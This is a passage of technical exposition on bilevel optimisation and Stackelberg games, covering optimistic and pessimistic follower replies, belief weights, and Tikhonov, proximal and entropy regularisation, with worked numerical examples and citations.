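κL_o(x) + (1 − κ)L_p(x)

for some weight κ between 0 and 1, which Beck and colleagues interpret as the probability that the follower cooperates. With κ = 1 this is the optimistic problem, and with κ = 0 it is the pessimistic one. In the game with T and B there are only two replies, so κ plays the same role as p.

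In the interval game, where x lies between −2 and 2, the weighted cost at x = 7/4 is −3/4 − 2κ, while the pessimist's decision, x = 2, has a cost of −1. The leader should therefore choose the optimist's decision whenever κ is above 1/8. Critical weights like this one are often more useful than a solution for a single κ. Beck and colleagues describe a method by Zheng and co-authors that finds them for linear problems without re-solving the problem for every weight.

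Weighting the two extremes can lead to a decision that both miss. In the example by Wang and colleagues with the large number C, the optimist and the pessimist both avoid strategy 3, but a leader with any weight κ between ε/C and 1 − ε/C chooses it. But sometimes no weight leads to the right decision. In the game with M and N, the leader's cost is 3 or 1 after M and 0 or 2 after N, depending on which of two equilibria the followers reach. The weighted cost is 3 − 2κ for M and 2 − 2κ for N, so the leader plays N whatever κ is. If the followers reach the second equilibrium with probability above ¾ after either decision, M has the lower expected cost. κ can't represent this belief, because the second equilibrium is the better one for the leader after M and the worse one after N.

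### Where the probabilities could come from

The probabilities are easiest to interpret when there are many followers. If an electricity tariff leaves 10,000 households indifferent about when to run their washing machines, and 40 per cent run them at night, the probability of choosing night is that share, which the supplier can measure.

With a single follower, the probability can describe what the leader doesn't know. In the framework of Buchholtzer and De Lara, each player has a belief about everything outside the players' control, including private facts such as a consumer's reluctance to shift consumption. Suppose Q costs the follower s more than R does, where s is tiny, possibly negative, and known only to the follower. The follower replies with Q when s is negative, so p is the probability that s is negative, however small s usually is. But a leader who can make a small concession should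 do that instead of relying on p, so the probabilities matter more when no concession is available, as in the duopoly with the public buyer.

A leader may also know how often the follower uses each of several solution methods, which matters because two exact methods can return different members of S(x). Assuming equal probabilities is a poor substitute for this knowledge, because the probabilities then depend on how the modeller lists the replies. If the modeller lists R as two separate replies with identical costs, the probability of Q falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the leader switches to T.

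With several leaders, shared probabilities can remove the contradiction between optimists who count on different equilibria. Suppose the two towns both believe that the hauliers are equally likely to go north or south. A town without a barrier expects noise damage of 5. A town with one expects a total cost of 4, made up of 3 for the barrier and 1 for noise damage, so both build. Their expected costs add up to 8, which is also their actual total cost. Beck and colleagues describe a more general model by Salas and Svensson in which each leader has its own belief, which may depend on all the leaders' decisions.

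### Existence and stability can still fail

Averaging doesn't remove the jump that can leave a pessimistic leader without a solution. In the game with L = −x + y and f = −xy, the leader's cost approaches −1 as x approaches 0 from below. At x = 0 its expected cost is the average reply, which equals −1 only if the leader is certain the follower will choose −1. With any other belief, or with any κ below 1, the leader has no solution.

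If S is both upper and lower semicontinuous and L is continuous, then L_o and L_p are lower semicontinuous, and so is any weighted sum of them. The partial cooperation problem therefore has a solution when X is compact. In the more general intermediate problem, the leader's objective can jump even where S(x) doesn't change abruptly, because the leader's beliefs p_j(x) may.

The intermediate value can jump both up and down, so it is also less stable than either extreme. Take L = x + y and f = 0, with both players choosing between −1 and 1. A leader who expects an average reply of 0 plays −1 and has an expected cost of −1. Adding y/n to the follower's cost changes the leader's cost to −2, and subtracting y/n changes it to 0, however large n is.

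Beck and colleagues know of no work on these models in which the leader's constraints depend on the follower's reply. Averaging over the follower's replies works better for costs than for constraints, because a constraint that holds on average may fail for the reply that occurs.

### A small term that makes the choice

Modellers often add a small strictly convex term to f so that they can use methods that need a unique reply. In the same game, with f = 0 and L = x + y, the optimistic value is −2 and the pessimistic value is 0. The table gives the result of adding each term to f with any positive α. In every row the leader's best decision is x = −1.

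| Term added to the follower's cost | Follower's reply | Leader's cost |
|---|---|---|
| αy² | 0 | −1 |
| α(y − ½)² | ½ | −½ |
| αL(x,y) | −1 | −2 |
| −αL(x,y) | 1 | 0 |

The last two terms are linear in y, not strictly convex, but here they also leave a single reply. None of the replies depends on α, so a modeller who makes α ten times smaller and gets the same answer has learned nothing about the follower. With the term α(y − t)², the reply is t for any t between −1 and 1, so the modeller selects the reply by choosing t and can produce any leader cost from −2 to 0.

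Even with the apparently neutral term αy², the selected reply depends on which variable the modeller uses to describe replies. In the duopoly with the public buyer, adding αy² makes firm 2 produce nothing, and firm 1's cost is −16. If the modeller instead describes the reply by firm 2's unused capacity, z = 4 − y, and adds αz², firm 2 produces 4 units, and firm 1's cost is −4.

### Tikhonov regularisation

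Tikhonov regularisation adds α‖y‖² to the follower's objective f and lets α shrink to zero. If Y is compact and convex and f is continuous and convex in y, the follower's reply for each fixed x converges to the point of S(x) closest to the origin.

The proof is short. Let y_α be the reply with the added term, and let z be any member of S(x). Then

f(x,y_α) + α‖y_α‖² ≤ f(x,z) + α‖z‖²

Since z is a best reply, f(x,z) ≤ f(x,y_α), and therefore ‖y_α‖ ≤ ‖z‖. As α shrinks, y_α can converge only to a best reply that is no further from the origin than any other. Because S(x) is convex, there is only one such reply.

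But the leader's decision also changes with α. In the game with L = −x + y and f = −xy, the follower's reply with the added term is x/(2α), or the nearer end of the interval [−1, 1] if x/(2α) lies outside it. The leader plays x = −2α, the follower replies with −1, and the leader's cost is −1 + 2α. These pairs of decisions converge to (0, −1) as α tends to 0. At the fixed decision x = 0, however, the follower's reply is 0 for every α. Combining the limiting decision x = 0 with the limiting reply rule therefore gives the leader a cost of 0. This is not a subgame perfect equilibrium, because the leader could lower its cost by choosing a slightly negative x.

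Caruso and colleagues describe the correction, which Morgan and Fioravante Patrone proved. At the limiting decision, the reply rule should use the limit of the replies the leader received, here −1. Everywhere else it should use the reply closest to the origin. If the pairs converge, the result is a subgame perfect equilibrium.

Tikhonov regularisation may select an equilibrium that is neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic one. In the interval game, it leads to x = 7/4 with the reply 0. In a smaller version, x lies between −½ and ½, and the follower is indifferent when x is between −¼ and ¼. With regularisation, the leader stays just below −¼. As the regularisation vanishes, the solution tends to x = −¼ with the reply 1, at a cost of −¾. The optimistic leader would play x = ¼ and expect a cost of −5/4, while the pessimistic problem has no solution.

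### Which limits are equilibria

The result for Tikhonov regularisation is a special case of the stability theorem that Caruso and colleagues prove for lower Stackelberg equilibria. On compact sets, any continuous term multiplied by an α that tends to zero satisfies the theorem's condition on the costs, so limits of equilibrium pairs are subgame perfect outcomes of the original game. The term doesn't have to be convex, because convexity matters only for making the follower's reply unique.

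All four terms in the table therefore lead to subgame perfect outcomes, so subgame perfection is no reason to prefer one of them. The theorem also assumes that the leader solves each altered problem globally. If the leader finds only local solutions, their sequence can converge to a decision that a rational leader would reject.

Compactness of the follower's choice set matters too. If the follower minimizes f(x,y) = exp(−y) over all real y, it has no best reply. Adding αy² with α > 0 gives it a unique best reply, about 4.7 for α = 0.001 and about 10.7 for α = 0.000001, but this reply goes to infinity as α shrinks to zero.

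### Using the leader's cost as the term

If y_α minimises f + αL, the steps in the Tikhonov proof give L(x,y_α) ≤ L_o(x). If it minimises f − αL, they give L(x,y_α) ≥ L_p(x). On compact sets with continuous costs, the leader's value in the altered game therefore converges, as α → 0, to V_o if the modeller adds αL and to V_p if the modeller subtracts it. For every α > 0, subtracting αL also gives an upper bound on the leader's cost under exactly optimal replies. If the leader's computed cost at x is 3, no exactly optimal reply to x can cost it more than 3.

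The idea goes back to work by D. A. Molodtsov in the 1970s. Antoniou (2025), in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Optimizing Pessimistic Bilevel Problems and Min-Max Problems*, uses it in algorithms that solve the follower's problem again for each candidate decision. Each solution must be the favourable or the unfavourable one. With the added term, the follower's loss is at most α times the range of L. Antoniou bounds the leader's error by that amount times a multiplier λ, and argues that λ is finite because the costs are bounded.

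The leader's error need not be bounded by a fixed multiple of α. Let f = y⁴ and L = y on the interval from −1 to 1. The exact reply is 0. Adding −αL moves the reply to the cube root of α/4, which is 0.1 for α = 0.004 and 0.01 for α = 0.000004. The leader's error is 25 times α in the first case and 2,500 times α in the second, and no finite λ works for all α. The error still tends to zero, but much more slowly than the bound suggests. *A regularization method for ill-posed bilevel optimization problems* (Bergounioux and Haddou, 2018) proves convergence to the pessimistic formulation under conditions modelled on Hoffman's lemma, which bounds a point's distance from a feasible set by a constant multiple of its constraint violation. If optimality is treated as a constraint, the quartic cost has no such bound.

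The term may also leave the follower with more than one best reply, although Antoniou presents it as making the reply unique. In the game with L = −x + y and f = −xy, subtracting αL gives the follower a cost of −(x + α)y + αx. The follower is now indifferent at x = −α instead of x = 0, and the pessimistic leader's problem still has no solution.

### Costs of moving

Proximal regularisation penalises distance from the follower's previous reply instead of distance from the origin. Starting from some y_0, the follower's n-th reply to x minimises

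f(x,y) + ‖y − y_{n−1}(x)‖²/(2γ_n)

where γ_n is positive and increases without limit. Under the same convexity and compactness conditions, the replies converge to a member of S(x). If the reply is a single number, the limit is the best reply closest to y_0. With several components it is a best reply, but not necessarily the closest one.

Caruso, Ceparano and Morgan interpret the penalty as a cost of moving, which makes the follower reluctant to change its earlier choice. They give the leader a similar cost, and the correction used for Tikhonov regularisation again produces a subgame perfect equilibrium when the pairs converge.

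The starting point y_0 now determines which reply is selected. In one of their examples, the leader minimizes L = x + y, with x between ½ and 2 and y between −1 and 1. The follower is indifferent up to x = 1 and prefers −1 beyond it. If y_0 = 1, the follower stays at 1 wherever it is indifferent, so the leader moves just past x = 1 to get the reply −1, and the limit is (1, −1), where L = 0. If y_0 = −1, the leader plays ½ and L = −½, the optimistic value. In general, the leader plays ½ if y_0 is below −½ and approaches 1 from above if y_0 is above −½.

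The behavioural reading makes sense if the follower has an established routine. If firm 2 already makes 2 units when the public buyer appears, and changing output is slightly costly, it will probably keep making 2. Firm 1 should then make 3 units and expect a cost of −9. The reading is less natural for the full procedure, in which the follower has a previous reply to every possible x. A follower has no habit for a decision the leader has never made, unless it applies the same routine to all the leader's decisions.

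### Entropy terms

In a finite game the follower's expected cost is linear in its probabilities, and an entropy term supplies the missing curvature. Suppose the follower chooses probabilities y_j to minimise

Σ_j y_j·c_j(x) + τ Σ_j y_j log y_j

where c_j(x) is the cost of reply j and τ is positive. Its unique best reply gives each y_j a probability proportional to exp(−c_j(x)/τ). Replies with equal costs get equal probabilities for every τ, and as τ shrinks, the probability of every costlier reply tends to zero. At a fixed x, entropy therefore selects the even mixture of the tied replies. *Lower Stackelberg equilibria* credits Mallozzi and Pardalos with a procedure that uses this kind of term to select a subgame perfect equilibrium.

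In the game with T and B, the follower replies with Q half the time, and both of the leader's actions have an expected cost of 2.5. The added term settles the follower's tie but leaves the leader indifferent.

The even mixture matters much less when the leader can move away from the tie. In the inspection game, with payoffs written as costs, cheating costs the firm 100p − 10 and complying costs it 0. At p = 1/10 the firm cheats half the time for every τ, which costs the inspector 4.85. If the inspector anticipates the firm's rule, it inspects with probability 0.168 when τ = 1, at a cost of 0.178, and with probability 0.109 when τ = 0.1, at a cost of 0.110. As τ shrinks, the inspector's cost approaches the optimistic value of 0.1, because it always inspects just often enough to discourage cheating.

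*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) uses a related term that penalises departures from a reference distribution r. The follower's probabilities are then proportional to r_j·exp(−c_j(x)/τ), so tied replies keep the proportions they have in r. If the leader's decision stays fixed as τ shrinks, the result is the intermediate problem in which the leader's beliefs come from r.

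### Several followers

Morgan and Patrone extended the Tikhonov approach to a leader with two followers. Adding α‖y_i‖² to each follower's cost makes their equilibrium unique if the game satisfies the weak form of Rosen's inequality, which requires "at least 0" instead of "greater than 0". The game between the two firms that choose investment satisfies the weak form when a = 1. Without a subsidy, adding αy_i² selects (0,0) from their continuum of equilibria for any positive α.

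At a = 2, adding a small strictly convex term doesn't make the equilibrium unique. Each firm's best reply changes from 2y_j to 2y_j/(1 + 2α), or to the nearer end of the interval if that value lies outside it, so (−1,−1) and (1,1) both remain equilibria until α exceeds ½. The coefficient of y_i² in the firms' original costs is also ½, so a term that large changes the game instead of selecting among its equilibria.

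### When the term describes the follower

An added term is justified as part of the model if it represents a cost the follower actually bears. Effort, storage and the trouble of changing a routine are plausible examples. The modeller should then estimate the term and keep it at its actual size, since letting α go to zero removes the cost that justified adding it. Taking the limit is a sensible approximation if the cost is real but too small to measure and nothing else of similar size affects the follower's choice.

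The last condition is hard to meet. Suppose the modeller adds αy² to a zero cost on the interval from −1 to 1, but the follower also has a slight preference for larger replies, worth sy. The follower then chooses the smaller of s/(2α) and 1. With α = 0.001, s = 0.002 is enough to move the reply from 0 to 1. A follower who ignores differences of 0.001 could also choose any reply in the interval, because αy² never exceeds that amount.

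Treating the added term as part of the follower's cost is most clearly justified when the modeller also builds the follower. Formenti and colleagues train a leader language model to write an answer and a follower language model to write an alternative intended to make a group of preference models disagree. The follower learns to optimise an objective that includes the penalty for departing from the reference, so the penalty belongs in its cost. Without the penalties, the game is zero-sum, so ties among the follower's best responses wouldn't affect the leader's value. The penalties limit how far the models drift during training, and together they make both players' strategies unique.

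If the term is only a numerical convenience, the modeller can test whether it matters by solving the problem with αL added and again with αL subtracted, for a small α. If the two values nearly agree, the choice among tied replies has little effect on what the leader can achieve. In the duopoly with the public buyer, the two values are −16 and −4, so a single value computed with αy² would mostly reflect the choice of term.
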